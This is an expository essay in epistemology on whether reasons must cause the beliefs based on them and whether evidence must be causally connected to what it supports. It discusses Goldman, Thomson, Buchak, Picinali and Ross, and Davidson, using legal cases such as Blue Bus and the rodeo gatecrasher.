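# Causal theories of evidential support, and when a reason must cause the conclusion it supports

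## Reasons, beliefs and the two causal claims

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, ask what connects a belief to the reasons for which a person holds it. The most common answer is that the connection is causal, meaning that the reasons help to produce or sustain the belief. Philosophers working on this question often start with cases of people who have good reasons but don't use them. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason* (2011), describes a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent grounds for thinking the defendant guilty. She disregards them and flips a quarter instead, taking heads to mean guilty and tails not guilty. It lands heads, so she believes, correctly, that he is guilty.

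The belief is true and she has ample evidence for it, but she deserves no credit for holding it. If the quarter had landed tails, she would have believed the opposite with the same evidence.

A reason is either a consideration that may count in favour of a belief or the mental state that presents that consideration to someone. For example, the reason could be the fact that the defendant's fingerprints are on the weapon, or the juror's knowledge of that fact. Causal accounts usually use the mental sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains, and perceptual experiences can count as reasons along with beliefs. Evidence supports a claim when it makes the claim more worthy of belief. Many philosophers treat a person's evidence and her reasons for belief as the same thing, but a court uses "evidence" to mean the fingerprints themselves. The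 court's usage helps distinguish the world from the juror's mind.

The juror has *propositional justification* for the claim that the defendant is guilty, which means that she has good enough reasons for it, whether or not she believes it for those reasons. She lacks *doxastic justification*, which a belief has when someone holds it in a justified way. Silva and Oliveira's *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* (2024) gives the usual three conditions for doxastic justification: the person has propositional justification for the claim, she believes the claim, and her belief is appropriately connected to the reasons that justify it. A person can have propositional justification without believing the claim. Suppose Simon has told a friend that he will be in tonight, and she knows he keeps his word. She has justification for believing that he is at home even if she never considers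 the question. Roderick Firth introduced the distinction in 1978, and it now has other labels, including "ex ante" and "ex post" justification and "justifiable" and "justified" belief.

Most epistemologists identify the appropriate connection with *basing*, the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. The juror bases her belief on the coin. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* gives a less eccentric example of failure. Two students, Anna and Barry, have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams, and both believe they will get an A. Anna bases her belief on her results, while Barry believes he will get an A because he hopes so.

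Nearly all epistemologists hold that justified belief requires basing. Silva and Oliveira discuss an argument against this from ethics. A man who pulls a child out of danger, meaning to harm the child years later, has still done something permissible, whatever his reasons. The argument is that a belief can likewise be justified whatever its basis. Oliveira replies that we do not choose beliefs as we choose actions, so calling a belief justified measures it against an ideal, traditionally that of believing the right thing for the right reason. Many epistemologists reject the premise about choice, or think that responsiveness to reasons is enough for agency. Still, anyone persuaded by the ethical parallel has to say that the coin-tossing juror's belief is justified as it stands, which is hard to believe.

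### Where the two claims apply

A murder conviction involves a longer chain than the part of it inside the juror's head. For a juror who uses her evidence, it runs:

*the killing → the fingerprints on the weapon → the juror's knowledge of the fingerprints → her belief that the defendant is guilty*

Someone who says that evidence has to be causal could mean either of two claims, which concern opposite ends of this chain. The *causal condition on evidence* requires evidence to be causally connected to the fact or event it is evidence for. It concerns the arrow from the killing to the fingerprints. A well-known related view is Alvin Goldman's causal theory of knowing, on which a person knows a fact only if the fact is causally connected with her believing it. On the *causal theory of basing*, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes or sustains the belief in a suitable way. This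 theory concerns the arrow from the juror's knowledge to her verdict. Neither claim concerns the middle arrow, by which the evidence reaches the juror through a witness or a photograph.

The two causal claims are easy to confuse. When someone looks at a table and believes that there is a table, an unbroken causal chain leads from the table to the belief, and the same word, "because", describes every step.

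Evidential support differs from both causal relations. The juror who reasons well infers the killing from the fingerprints, and so reasons from effect to cause. Some good evidence is not an effect of the crime at all. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (2010), lists what some jurors know about a Mr Mansour: he had a motive, he had earlier threatened the victim, several eyewitnesses place him at the scene, and his fingerprints are all over the weapon. The killing may explain the fingerprints, but it cannot explain the motive or the threat, which came first. So a sensible causal condition on evidence should require some causal connection between the evidence and the fact, in either direction, rather than require that the fact caused the evidence.

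Either link can hold without the other. In the coin-tosser's trial, the fingerprints and the testimony are causally connected to the crime but do not affect her belief. The coin toss, which has no connection to the crime, determines what she believes.

The coin is arguably no evidence of anything, which would explain why the first link is missing. But another of Turri's characters, Mr Ponens, holds his belief for a good reason. He knows that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play the Pistons, so he concludes that the Spurs will win. His two premises cause his conclusion, but the win cannot have caused anything he now knows, because it has not happened yet. A defender of the causal condition could look for a common cause of the coming win and the evidence for it, perhaps the strength of the team. That may rescue the causal condition, but it does not affect whether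 Mr Ponens has based his belief on his premises, which depends on what goes on in him.

### Kinds of cause

"Cause" is a loose word, and disputes about basing often turn on which kind of cause is at issue.

Some causes *produce* an effect and others *sustain* it. When a plant hangs from a ceiling, the person who hung it produced its position and the rope sustains it; the rope example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Causal theorists generally accept either kind of cause. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) summarizes the causal view as requiring a reason to be at least part of what "causes or causally sustains" the belief. Turri adds that the condition applies at a time, so the basis of a belief can change while the belief stays the same. Suppose the juror, embarrassed about the quarter, reviews the testimony a week after the trial and now keeps her opinion because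 of it. Although the coin produced her belief, the testimony now sustains it, so she believes for a good reason on a theory that counts sustaining causes.

Forgotten reasons are a problem for the view that only sustaining causes matter, however. Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia have no idea where they learned it. Their original reason no longer sustains the belief, but it would be odd to call them all unjustified. One response is that the belief is still based on the reason that produced it. Another is that they have a present reason, since they feel sure that tigers are native to Asia and such feelings have proved reliable before.

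A cause can also be *contributing* or *sufficient*. Suppose a table has a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, and either the four corner legs or the middle leg could hold it up alone. Each corner leg is a contributing cause of the table's standing. The four together are a sufficient cause, and so is the middle leg. The table's standing is therefore overdetermined, meaning that two or more causes are operating and each would have been enough by itself. Beliefs are often overdetermined, or at least have several supports, so Turri requires only that a reason be part of the cause. He leaves open whether basing comes in degrees, with a belief based more on the reasons that do more to cause it, or whether a reason must contribute some minimum amount to count at all.

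Andreas and Guenther (2022) define *counterfactual dependence* as follows: one event depends counterfactually on another if it would not have occurred had the other not occurred. For example, a lamp's being lit depends counterfactually on its being plugged in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the best-known attempt to explain causation by such dependence is David Lewis's 1973 theory, which determines what would have happened by comparing possible worlds for similarity.

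An effect does not always depend on its cause, though. In an example from *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997), a timer switches a lamp on at seven o'clock, and a person in the room would have switched it on had the timer failed. The timer caused the lamp to light, but the lamp's being lit does not depend on the timer, because the person would have lit it anyway. The person would have caused the light if the timer had failed, but actually caused nothing. Similarly, a reason can be available and adequate for a belief without causing it. Whether someone can hold a belief for such a reason is among the main disagreements between causal theorists and their opponents.

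An *intervention* sets one factor from outside, with the others held fixed, to see whether the outcome changes. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm because falling air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand doesn't affect the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* calls the kind of change required "surgical", and shows why ordinary manipulation may fall short of it. If an experimenter checks the air pressure before deciding where to set the needle, its position may still correlate with storms although neither causes the other. Using a randomising device to set the needle would prevent this. The intervention also must not affect the outcome except through the factor being set. A doctor who gives patients a useless drug can make them better through the placebo effect, and the drug will appear to have worked.

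If we turn the quarter over before the juror sees it and leave her knowledge of the trial unchanged, her verdict flips. If we instead remove her knowledge of the fingerprints and leave the quarter alone, her verdict stays the same. The result is clear because her belief depended on only one thing. When a belief is overdetermined, it can survive the removal of a reason that was helping to support it. Similarly, a five-legged table still stands without its middle leg, even if that leg was helping to hold it up. To find out what the middle leg can bear, we have to remove the corner legs as well.

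### Basing and the quality of reasons

None of this vocabulary settles whether a reason is good. Korcz says explicitly that a causal analysis of basing does not commit anyone to a causal theory of justification or knowledge, because basing concerns how a belief is tied to its reasons, and what makes those reasons good enough is a separate question. The juror's case supports this, since a causal theory of basing correctly implies that the coin is her reason, but she is unjustified because the coin is a bad reason. A causal theory of justification is more ambitious. The standard example is process reliabilism, Goldman's view that a belief is justified when a reliable process of belief formation produced it. One can accept a causal theory of basing and reject reliabilism by holding, for instance, that a reason is good because of its logical or probabilistic relation to the conclusion.

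A belief may be based on good reasons and still be unjustified. Turri imagines two jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper, who both know the four facts about Mansour and infer his guilt from them. Miss Proper sees that the facts make guilt overwhelmingly likely. Miss Improper thinks so too, but because of a tea-leaf reading. She has excellent reasons and bases her belief on them, but intuitively her belief is unjustified.

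A natural objection is that the tea leaves have become part of her basis, so that she believes for a mixture of good and bad reasons. Turri answers with a case in which the believer uses no additional reasons. Mr Lacy knows the same two things about the Spurs as Mr Ponens, uses only those two premises, and reaches the same conclusion, but by a rule that would let him infer anything from any two premises. By stipulation, the premises cause the conclusion in both men by a normal route, and both men consider them impeccable reasons for it. Turri's verdict is that Lacy's belief is still unjustified. That seems right, and it means that someone could know every reason on which a belief rests, and know that each was excellent, without knowing whether the believer had used them competently. Silva and Oliveira accordingly consider a revised condition on which a justified belief must be *properly*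 based on its reasons, but they leave open what "properly" means.

Korcz's point needs one qualification. A causal theory of basing is not by itself a theory of justification, but most of its defenders also hold that a reason justifies a belief only if the belief is based on it. Together, these claims imply that a reason justifies a belief only if it is among the belief's causes. In *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause*, Schönherr (2022) argues that a reason merely disposed to sustain a belief can sometimes justify it without causing anything. If he is right, causal theorists must give up either their account of basing or the claim that justification requires basing.

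## Whether evidence must be causally connected to the fact it supports

Fingerprints on a weapon count against a suspect because his hand put them there. Cases like this suggest that cause and effect always link evidence to its subject. Yudkowsky states this view in *What is Evidence?*, an essay for general readers, where he defines evidence as an event "entangled, by links of cause and effect" with whatever someone wants to know about. For example, light bounces off an untied shoelace and enters the eye, and the brain ends up in a state that matches the shoelace. Philosophers have tried to turn this idea into an exact requirement since the 1960s, first to analyse knowledge and later to explain what seems wrong with deciding court cases on statistics.

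### Goldman's causal theory of knowing

Goldman (1967) wrote *A Causal Theory of Knowing* in response to a problem that Edmund Gettier had raised four years earlier. On the traditional analysis, someone knows a claim if it is true, she believes it, and she has adequate evidence for it. Gettier found cases that meet these conditions but aren't knowledge. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, since Jones owned one for years and has just offered him a ride in one. Smith picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones was driving a rented car and owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but he doesn't know that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona.

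Goldman argued that Smith lacks knowledge because Brown's being in Barcelona makes his belief true but has nothing to do with why he holds it. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, he would have known. Goldman therefore proposed that a person knows a fact if and only if the fact is causally connected in an "appropriate" way with her believing it. Appropriate connections include perception, memory, and some causal chains that involve inference. He restricted the proposal to empirical knowledge and left mathematics to the traditional analysis.

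The causal connection in Goldman's theory runs from the fact to the belief, so it covers more than the causal condition on evidence, which concerns only the link between the evidence and the fact. Goldman was inclined to think that inference is a causal process, as the causal theory of basing implies, but he did not make his theory depend on this.

In Goldman's lava example, the part of the causal chain outside the traveller's mind matters most. She sees solidified lava around the countryside and infers that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the eruption left the lava there, she knows that the mountain erupted. Now suppose that someone removed all the lava after the eruption, and a century later a man who knew nothing of the real volcano put down lava to make it look as if there had been one. The traveller sees the same thing and her conclusion is still true, but she doesn't know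 it, because the eruption did not cause the lava she sees. She is equally reasonable in both versions, so even if knowledge requires a causal link, rational belief may not.

Goldman added that someone who relies on inference must correctly reconstruct the important links in the causal chain. Suppose a reporter sees an event and files an accurate story, but a misprint inserts a "not" that reverses its meaning. A reader overlooks the "not" and so believes what the reporter wrote. An unbroken causal chain leads from the event to his true belief, but he is mistaken about the chain, so he doesn't know that the event happened.

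The fact does not have to cause the belief, because both can have a common cause. Suppose a man tells a friend on Sunday that he will go downtown on Monday. The friend believes him, and the man goes. The trip came after the belief, so it cannot have caused it, but the man's intention caused both. If he had changed his mind and kidnappers had then forced him downtown, the friend's belief would have been true by accident.

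A falling barometer is evidence of a storm in the same way. We can reason back from the falling needle to the drop in air pressure and then forward to the storm. If the needle is jammed, the first step fails, and the reading is not evidence of a storm, however closely pressure and storms are related. And if we already know the pressure, we learn nothing more about the weather from the needle.

General truths are harder for Goldman's theory to explain. People know that all humans are mortal, but it is hard to see how that general fact could cause anyone to believe it, since people observe only particular deaths. Goldman responded by allowing logical relations into the causal structure, on the principle that *if x is logically related to y, and y is a cause of z, then x is a cause of z.* Suppose the deaths of George, John and Oscar cause someone to believe that each was mortal, and she infers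 that all humans are. Because the general fact is logically related to each instance, it counts as a cause of her belief in it.

The principle is too broad. In a seminar handout, *An Application in Epistemology* (2021), Selim Berker points out that "logically related" sometimes has to mean "entails" and sometimes "is entailed by", and that the principle fails on both readings. Suppose I drop a piece of chalk and it breaks. On the first reading, the principle wrongly implies that the breakage was caused by the fact that I dropped the chalk and there are infinitely many primes, since this fact entails that I dropped the chalk. On the second, it wrongly implies that the breakage was caused by the existence of the set containing only that piece of chalk, since my dropping the chalk entails that the set exists.

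Berker would replace logical relations with *grounding*, the relation between a fact and the facts in virtue of which it holds. Someone in the room owns a dog in virtue of Ellie's being there and owning one, but the chalk does not break in virtue of the number of primes. This repair is better, but it gives up the claim that the connection is purely causal. Goldman abandoned the causal theory in 1976, and Berker says it has virtually no defenders in epistemology today, although arguments in the philosophy of mathematics and metaethics still often rely on some version of it.

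### Buses, cabs and probabilities

The causal requirement has lasted longer in discussions of legal proof. Suppose a carelessly driven bus injures a pedestrian, and nobody knows which company it belonged to. In *Blue Bus*, the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses on the route. In *Green Bus*, the Green Bus Company runs half of the buses, and an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time says the bus was Green's.

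In the first case the probability that the company is responsible is simply 0.8. In the second, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(Green, given the testimony) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Civil courts ask whether a claim is more probable than not, and both claims easily meet that standard. But many people would hold Green liable and hesitate to hold Blue liable. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* presents this hesitation as the usual response to the statistical case. The two claims are equally probable, so probability can't explain the different verdicts.

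In Thomson's version of the case, from *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night in a town where six out of ten cabs belong to Red Cab. Lawyers say that such a case lacks "individualized" evidence against the defendant. Thomson suspects that the missing evidence is evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the supposed fact that the defendant caused the harm.

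Thomson allows for several kinds of causal connection. If a witness says that the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way to him. If Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening which turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of its cabs caused the accident. If a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on and the driver seemed drunk, his drunkenness could explain both crashes as their common cause. She thinks Red Cab's share of the cabs in town has none of these connections to the accident.

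Thomson accepts some statistical evidence. Suppose a rejected job applicant shows that an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population. Thomson counts these figures as individualized evidence because an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and his rejection.

Thomson appeals to luck to explain why the causal link matters even though it need not make guilt any more probable. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, so he is entitled to think it 95% probable that Bert will lose. But even if Bert does lose, Alfred didn't know that he would. Alice learns that the seller tore up Bertha's stub before the draw. Bertha therefore cannot win, and the fact that Alice relies on causes Bertha to lose. Thomson says that Alice, unlike Alfred, has a guarantee, and that a jury should not impose liability when it would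 be just luck if its verdict were true.

Thomson does not ask jurors to be certain that they have a guarantee. In a civil case they need only think it more probable than not that they have one. The jurors in Green Bus can think that the green bus probably caused the testimony, even though the witness is wrong 20% of the time. In Blue Bus the jurors have nothing that could be a guarantee, however large the company's share.

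Buchak (2014), in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, uses similar cases to distinguish belief from *credence*, a person's degree of confidence in a claim. Her witness errs a quarter of the time, so the probability in Green Bus is only 0.75, but she thinks we should believe that Green is responsible and should not believe that Blue is. In another example, someone stole your phone while you were out of the room, and only Jake and Barbara were there. If men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones, your credence that Jake did it should be about 0.91. You should bet on Jake if you have to bet, but you should not believe that he took the phone or blame him for it. He could fairly protest that you know nothing about him in particular. If men and women steal equally often and a witness who is right 90% of the time saw him take it, you can believe that he did, even though your credence is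 slightly lower.

Buchak shows that the two kinds of evidence can stand up equally well to further evidence. Suppose a new, independent witness who is right 75% of the time names the other company. With the numbers used above, the probability falls from 0.8 to about 0.57 in both bus cases. Since the probability changes identically in both cases, she concludes that something else about the evidence makes belief rational. She tentatively suggests that it is causal. If Jake is guilty, his guilt may have caused a guilty look, but it did not cause him to be a man.

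Even if Buchak is right about these cases, causation may not explain every gap between confidence and belief. Jackson (2020) groups naked statistics and lotteries with hedged assertions, which also seem to raise credence without producing belief. A witness who says "I think it was green, but don't quote me" may have seen the green bus just as a confident witness did. In that case the causal link is present, but belief still seems premature. This suggests that a unified explanation would have to rely on something other than causation, though it doesn't refute a causal condition, which is only meant to be necessary, not sufficient.

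### Stating the condition

Buchak says little about which causal link she means. Picinali and Ross (2025), in *Against Causal Conditions*, try to specify it, and revise each formulation after finding a counterexample.

They begin with *but-for cause*, the condition that a rational belief in an event must rest on evidence that would not exist if the event had not happened. A belief in an event that never happened fails this condition, because the evidence exists without the event. So only true beliefs could be rational, and a jury would have to know that a verdict was correct before it could tell whether it was entitled to reach it. Evidence can be both overwhelming and misleading, and it is hard to call people who follow it irrational, though some philosophers do hold that only true beliefs are rational. Goldman's traveller, looking at planted lava, also fails this condition, although she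 reasons well.

*Hypothetical cause* avoids this by having us suppose that the event occurred and ask whether it would be the most plausible causal explanation of the evidence. If the bus belonged to Green, that would best explain why the witness said it did, but the bus belonging to Blue wouldn't explain why Blue runs 80% of the buses. The condition therefore separates the two cases and still allows rational people to be wrong.

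But suppose that Blue runs every bus in the jurisdiction and there are no private buses. The accident did not cause the monopoly, but it would be absurd not to believe that a Blue bus was responsible. (In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, the 1945 case behind these examples, the company held the only franchise for a bus line on the street, and the court still thought the evidence too weak. Picinali and Ross stipulate that there are no stray buses.) The monopoly guarantees the conclusion, so Picinali and Ross exempt deductive inference and apply the condition only to *ampliative* inference, in which the conclusion goes beyond what the premises guarantee. One odd consequence is that evidence of a 99.9% share needs a causal link to the accident but evidence of a 100% share does not.

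The inheritance case poses a more serious problem for *restricted hypothetical cause*. Someone has pushed a rich, elderly person out of a window. Alfred, who had recently married the victim after a short online relationship, is the sole heir and has large gambling debts. He has also served fifteen years for killing another rich, elderly spouse in the same way. Nothing exonerates him, and it seems reasonable to believe he did it. But his debts and his record, like Mansour's motive and threat, came before the killing and so cannot be its effects.

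The condition rules out rational belief about the future as well as belief in Alfred's guilt. If it were true, someone who puts a tray of water in a working freezer could not rationally believe that the water will turn to ice. A defender could plausibly deny that we should believe Alfred guilty, but that would not answer the objection about the future. English courts admit evidence of motive and past behaviour, but admitting evidence doesn't mean treating it as enough, and the case against Alfred is a little like the case against Jake.

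The next formulation, *causal connection*, is closer to what Goldman and Thomson had in mind. It requires that the evidence plausibly caused the event, was caused by it, or shares a common cause with it. Alfred's debts may have led him to murder, so they qualify.

Picinali and Ross then consider a heist. Only Lynn, Jerry and Ben could plausibly have entered the room from which a jewel has disappeared. Lynn was at a conference on the other side of the world and Jerry was in a coma, so it seems reasonable to believe that Ben took it. Lynn's conference and Jerry's coma neither caused the theft nor resulted from it. The belief still meets the causal requirement, because other evidence has a causal link to the theft: Ben knew that the jewel was there, and this may have led him to steal it. But all three suspects knew that. Only the alibis single out Ben, and they have no obvious causal connection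 to his guilt.

The requirement that evidence be causally connected to the fact it supports excludes almost nothing if distant connections count. For example, a man who saw a comet yesterday might take it as evidence that he will hear he has won the lottery. The comet and the announcement do have common causes, if we go back as far as the beginning of the universe, and the same is true of almost any evidence and almost any event.

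So the connection must be close, a requirement called *proximate causal connection*. This excludes the comet, and Picinali and Ross find no counterexample to it. But they find that the Blue Bus statistics meet the requirement. If the company had not bought its buses, the statistics would not exist and no company bus could have hit anyone. The purchase is therefore a fairly close common cause of the evidence and the supposed event.

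L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher case has the same structure. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid, and there are no tickets to show who did. The organisers sue one spectator on the ground that the probability that he climbed the fence is 0.501. The decision to hold the rodeo led to both the attendance figures and, if he is guilty, his climbing the fence. The formulation that avoids the counterexamples therefore admits the evidence that Thomson and Buchak wanted a causal condition to exclude.

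### Replies and the rival explanation

Thomson wrote that the facts in her cab case suggest no common cause, a claim Picinali and Ross find surprising. She might answer that buying a fleet explains how a red cab could have been on the road, but not why a red cab rather than a green one caused the accident. The drunken party would explain that. But a larger fleet does make an accident with a red cab more likely, and a party or a motive does no more than that. To exclude the fleet, Thomson needs an account of explanation that distinguishes it from a party or a motive, and calling the required connection "causal" does not provide one.

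Another reply uses Goldman's demand for reconstruction. Berker notes that this already answers the worry about the Big Bang, since hardly anyone can trace the important links from it to a particular belief. The demand also rules out the comet case, since the man who saw the comet certainly can't trace the links. But it doesn't rule out Blue Bus, because a juror can easily trace how the company's purchases led to its market share and may have led to the accident.

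De Grefte and Gebharter (2021), in *The causal theory of knowledge revisited*, defend Goldman's theory by changing the account of causation. The main objection to the theory is that the required connection can hold by luck, and they argue that an interventionist account of causation removes the problem. A well-known example of such luck is a driver who sees the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. The barn causes his belief in the normal way, but he was lucky to look at that one. An interventionist can ask what would happen if we replaced the barn with a painted front and left everything else alone. He would still believe that he was looking at a barn, so his belief does not track the difference. (Replacing it with an empty field would change his belief, so an interventionist also has to say which replacements matter.)

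The same test seems to separate the testimony from the market share in the bus case, but it also excludes the barometer, which is good evidence of a storm. If we could set from outside which company's bus hit the pedestrian, the testimony would usually change and the market share would stay at 80%. But if we set off a storm without changing the air pressure, the barometer needle would not move. We can readmit the barometer by allowing interventions on the common cause, since changing the pressure changes both the needle and the chance of a storm. Doing so also readmits the market share, since changing the size of Blue's fleet changes both the share and the chance that a Blue bus hits someone. An interventionist account of knowledge may still handle the barn cases, but as a test of evidence it has the same trouble with common causes as the formulations that Picinali and Ross examined.

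The main rival explanation appeals to *sensitivity* instead of causation. Evidence for a claim is sensitive if we would not have had it had the claim been false. The witness probably would not have named Green if the bus had not been Green's, whereas Blue would still run 80% of the buses even if this one had not been Blue's. Buchak mentions sensitivity as an alternative to her causal suggestion, and Picinali and Ross trace a legal version, by Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, to Thomson's argument.

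Sensitivity handles some cases better than causation does. If Ben had not been the thief, the thief would have had to be Lynn or Jerry, and that person would have lacked an alibi. The alibis are therefore sensitive evidence against Ben, and showing this doesn't require finding a causal link between a coma and a theft. Blue's monopoly is also sensitive evidence that the bus was Blue's, because if the bus had belonged to someone else, Blue would not have run every bus.

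The inheritance is a harder case. If someone else had pushed the victim, Alfred would have had the same debts and the same record. We could say that without Alfred there would have been no murder, and so no evidence of one, but we could equally say that without the Blue bus there would have been no accident. If we take the crime and the accident as given, the evidence is insensitive in both cases, although many people would believe Alfred guilty and suspend judgement about Blue.

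The barometer is a problem for sensitivity too. Philosophers usually assess counterfactuals by holding the past fixed, and in that case the needle would have fallen even if the storm had not arrived. The reading counts as sensitive only if we suppose that the pressure would also have been different. Sensitivity also shares a defect with but-for cause, because evidence for a false claim is automatically insensitive: we have the evidence even though the claim is false. This is acceptable in a condition on knowledge, which requires truth, but not in a condition on rational belief.

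One can also reject the intuition that all of these accounts try to explain. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that statistical evidence should be enough by itself for a civil ruling or even a criminal conviction. This view has the advantage of treating equal probabilities equally. But in the rodeo case, if a probability of 0.501 is enough against one spectator, it is enough against each of the others, so the organisers could collect the admission fee from all thousand, including the 499 who had paid.

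## The argument that a reason must cause the belief based on it

A juror can have evidence with impeccable causal connections to the crime and still not use it. The causal theory of basing is about using it, and the main argument for the theory starts from explanation rather than from crimes or fingerprints. Schönherr calls it the Argument from Explanation and gives it two premises:

1. Someone bases a belief on a reason only if the reason explains, at least in part, why she holds the belief.
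2. A reason explains why she holds the belief only if it is part of the belief's causal history.

It follows that someone bases a belief on a reason only if the reason is part of the belief's causal history. This conclusion is fairly modest, since it allows a belief to have many causes and does not imply that every cause of a belief is a reason for it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Causal theorists took a long time to state it. In 2011, Turri complained that many epistemologists treated the causal theory as the default although nobody had given a clear, explicit argument for it. He expected some people to attribute its popularity to philosophical fashion.

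### Davidson on acting for a reason

The idea behind the argument comes from the philosophy of action. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson opposed the widely accepted view that reasons do not cause the actions they explain. One argument for that view was that causal claims depend on laws, which we learn by induction, whereas we can usually tell why someone acted without knowing any serious law. Davidson agreed that explaining an action by its reasons does not require laws, but he thought the explanation could still be causal.

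On Davidson's account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that her action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do so. This desire and belief show what appealed to him about the action. But a person can have a desire and belief that would make sense of an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason.

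To adapt one of Davidson's examples, suppose that James wants to please his mother and to hear the choir, and knows that going to church will do both. Either desire would make his going reasonable, but he may go only for the choir. What makes the choir his reason is that he goes *because* he wants to hear it. Davidson argued that we understand this "because" if it is causal, and that his opponents had not said what else it could mean.

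Many of those opponents, influenced by Wittgenstein, held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm as he approaches a turn, and we understand what he is doing once we see that he is signalling. Davidson replied that placing the reason and the action in the same pattern does not explain how they are connected. The driver may know that he ought to signal and yet raise his arm to wave to a friend. Davidson agreed that describing an action in terms of its reason can explain it, but pointed out that we also describe events in terms of their causes, as when we call an injury a burn.

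*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* defends Davidson's opponents. To explain why James acts on one desire rather than the other, a causal theorist has to add that the desire to hear the choir was stronger, and someone who rejects the causal theory can say the same thing. But this reply needs an account of strength that avoids two problems. If the stronger desire is the one James considers more important, it won't always be the one he acts on, because people sometimes act against their best judgement. If it is the one that has more effect on what he does, strength seems to be a causal notion.

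### Must a reason explain the belief?

In *Basing is Conjuring*, Neta (2015) extends Davidson's point to belief and tries to state it without taking a position on causation. The argument's first premise is his claim that a reason *for which* someone believes something is always a reason *why* she believes it.

The converse is false, as Neta shows with the case of So-Hyun. Her friend Adede points at a hairless dog and calls it a Chinese Crested. The remark makes So-Hyun notice the dog and remember what the breed looks like, and she concludes that the dog is a Chinese Crested. But she does not trust Adede about dogs, even though Adede is trustworthy and So-Hyun has evidence of this. Adede's remark is a good reason to believe the conclusion, and it helps explain why So-Hyun believes it. But it is not a reason for which she believes it, because she relies on her memory of the breed instead.

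Most of what explains a belief is not a reason for it. A belief about dogs, for example, would not last long without a working brain and a supply of oxygen, but nobody bases the belief on oxygen. Schönherr quotes Evans, who calls this the problem of "overabundant sustainers". A complete theory of basing must therefore say which causes count as reasons, but the problem is no objection to the first premise, which requires only that a reason explain the belief.

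To test the premise, we need a case in which someone has a good reason for a belief and appreciates it, but the reason does not explain the belief. Neta constructed such a case in later work, and Schönherr uses it to support the argument. Toshiro watches a CNN report that Russian forces have bombed civilian targets in Syria. He considers CNN trustworthy on the subject and thinks the report justifies him in believing that the bombing happened. He does believe it, but subliminal messages from his television produced the belief a few milliseconds before he finished taking in the report. The messages also gave him a temporary aphasia that prevents him from combining his trust in CNN with what CNN reported.

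The aphasia matters because otherwise the report might have started to sustain the belief as soon as Toshiro understood it. As the case stands, the report neither produced the belief nor sustains it. The subliminal messages explain why Toshiro believes that the bombing happened. As the first premise predicts, it seems wrong to say that he bases his belief on the report.

If the report were Toshiro's reason just because he would cite it when asked, we could no longer distinguish a reason from a rationalisation, which is a reason given for a conclusion reached on other grounds. This makes the first premise hard to give up. Schönherr himself finds it compelling as a claim about basing, and doubts only that justification requires a reason to explain the belief.

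### Must the explanation be causal?

Turri argues for the second step from the idea that reasons are "difference-makers". If you thought a juror believed the defendant guilty because of an eyewitness's testimony, and then learned that the testimony made no difference to whether she believed it or how strongly, you would conclude that the testimony was not her reason. Similarly, if an engineer told you that a structural fault made no difference to a bridge's collapse, you would conclude that the fault did not cause it. If reasons are causes, we should expect them to make a difference.

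Turri uses a baseball example to argue that something weaker than causation is not enough. The Red Sox are playing the Yankees in the deciding game of a series. Curt Schilling pitches brilliantly for the Red Sox, who win 2–0. Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse throughout, but he would have pitched and won if Schilling had not pitched. Turri stipulates that Martinez has been ill and has not pitched earlier in the series, so he cannot have helped by tiring or discouraging the Yankees.

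Martinez's relation to the win is an example of what Marshall Swain calls *pseudo-overdetermination*. Martinez did not cause the win, but he would have if the actual cause had been absent. Swain holds that a person can base a belief on a reason related to it in this way. Turri objects that we explain the win by citing Schilling, not Martinez, and that a reason that only would have produced a belief likewise does not explain why someone holds it.

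This seems right about the win, but "difference-maker" is ambiguous. If Schilling had not pitched, the Red Sox would still have won, because Martinez would have replaced him. So in the most obvious sense, Schilling made no difference to *whether* they won either. He differs from Martinez because he contributed to the actual win. But if making a difference means contributing to the actual outcome, the claim that reasons are difference-makers is already close to the claim that they are causes, and a critic could reasonably say that Turri has assumed what he set out to prove. Turri does say that the relevant kind of difference involves more than counterfactual dependence, and he admits that he has no clear intuitions about whether overdetermining causes make a difference.

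Martinez does explain why the Red Sox would have won even without Schilling. Similarly, an unused reason may explain why a person would still hold a belief after losing its actual basis. This is different from explaining why the person holds the belief now, so the example does not refute the second premise. But it shows only that one non-causal relation fails to explain a belief. A full defense of the premise would also have to examine other non-causal relations.

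Schönherr mentions two kinds of explanation that are certainly not causal. First, if A is true, the statement "A or B" is true because A is true, but A's truth does not cause it to be true. Second, if all sparrows are grey, this explains in a sense why Tweety the sparrow is grey, because it entails that he is. Schönherr thinks that neither kind is a serious candidate for how reasons explain beliefs, though he does not argue the point at length.

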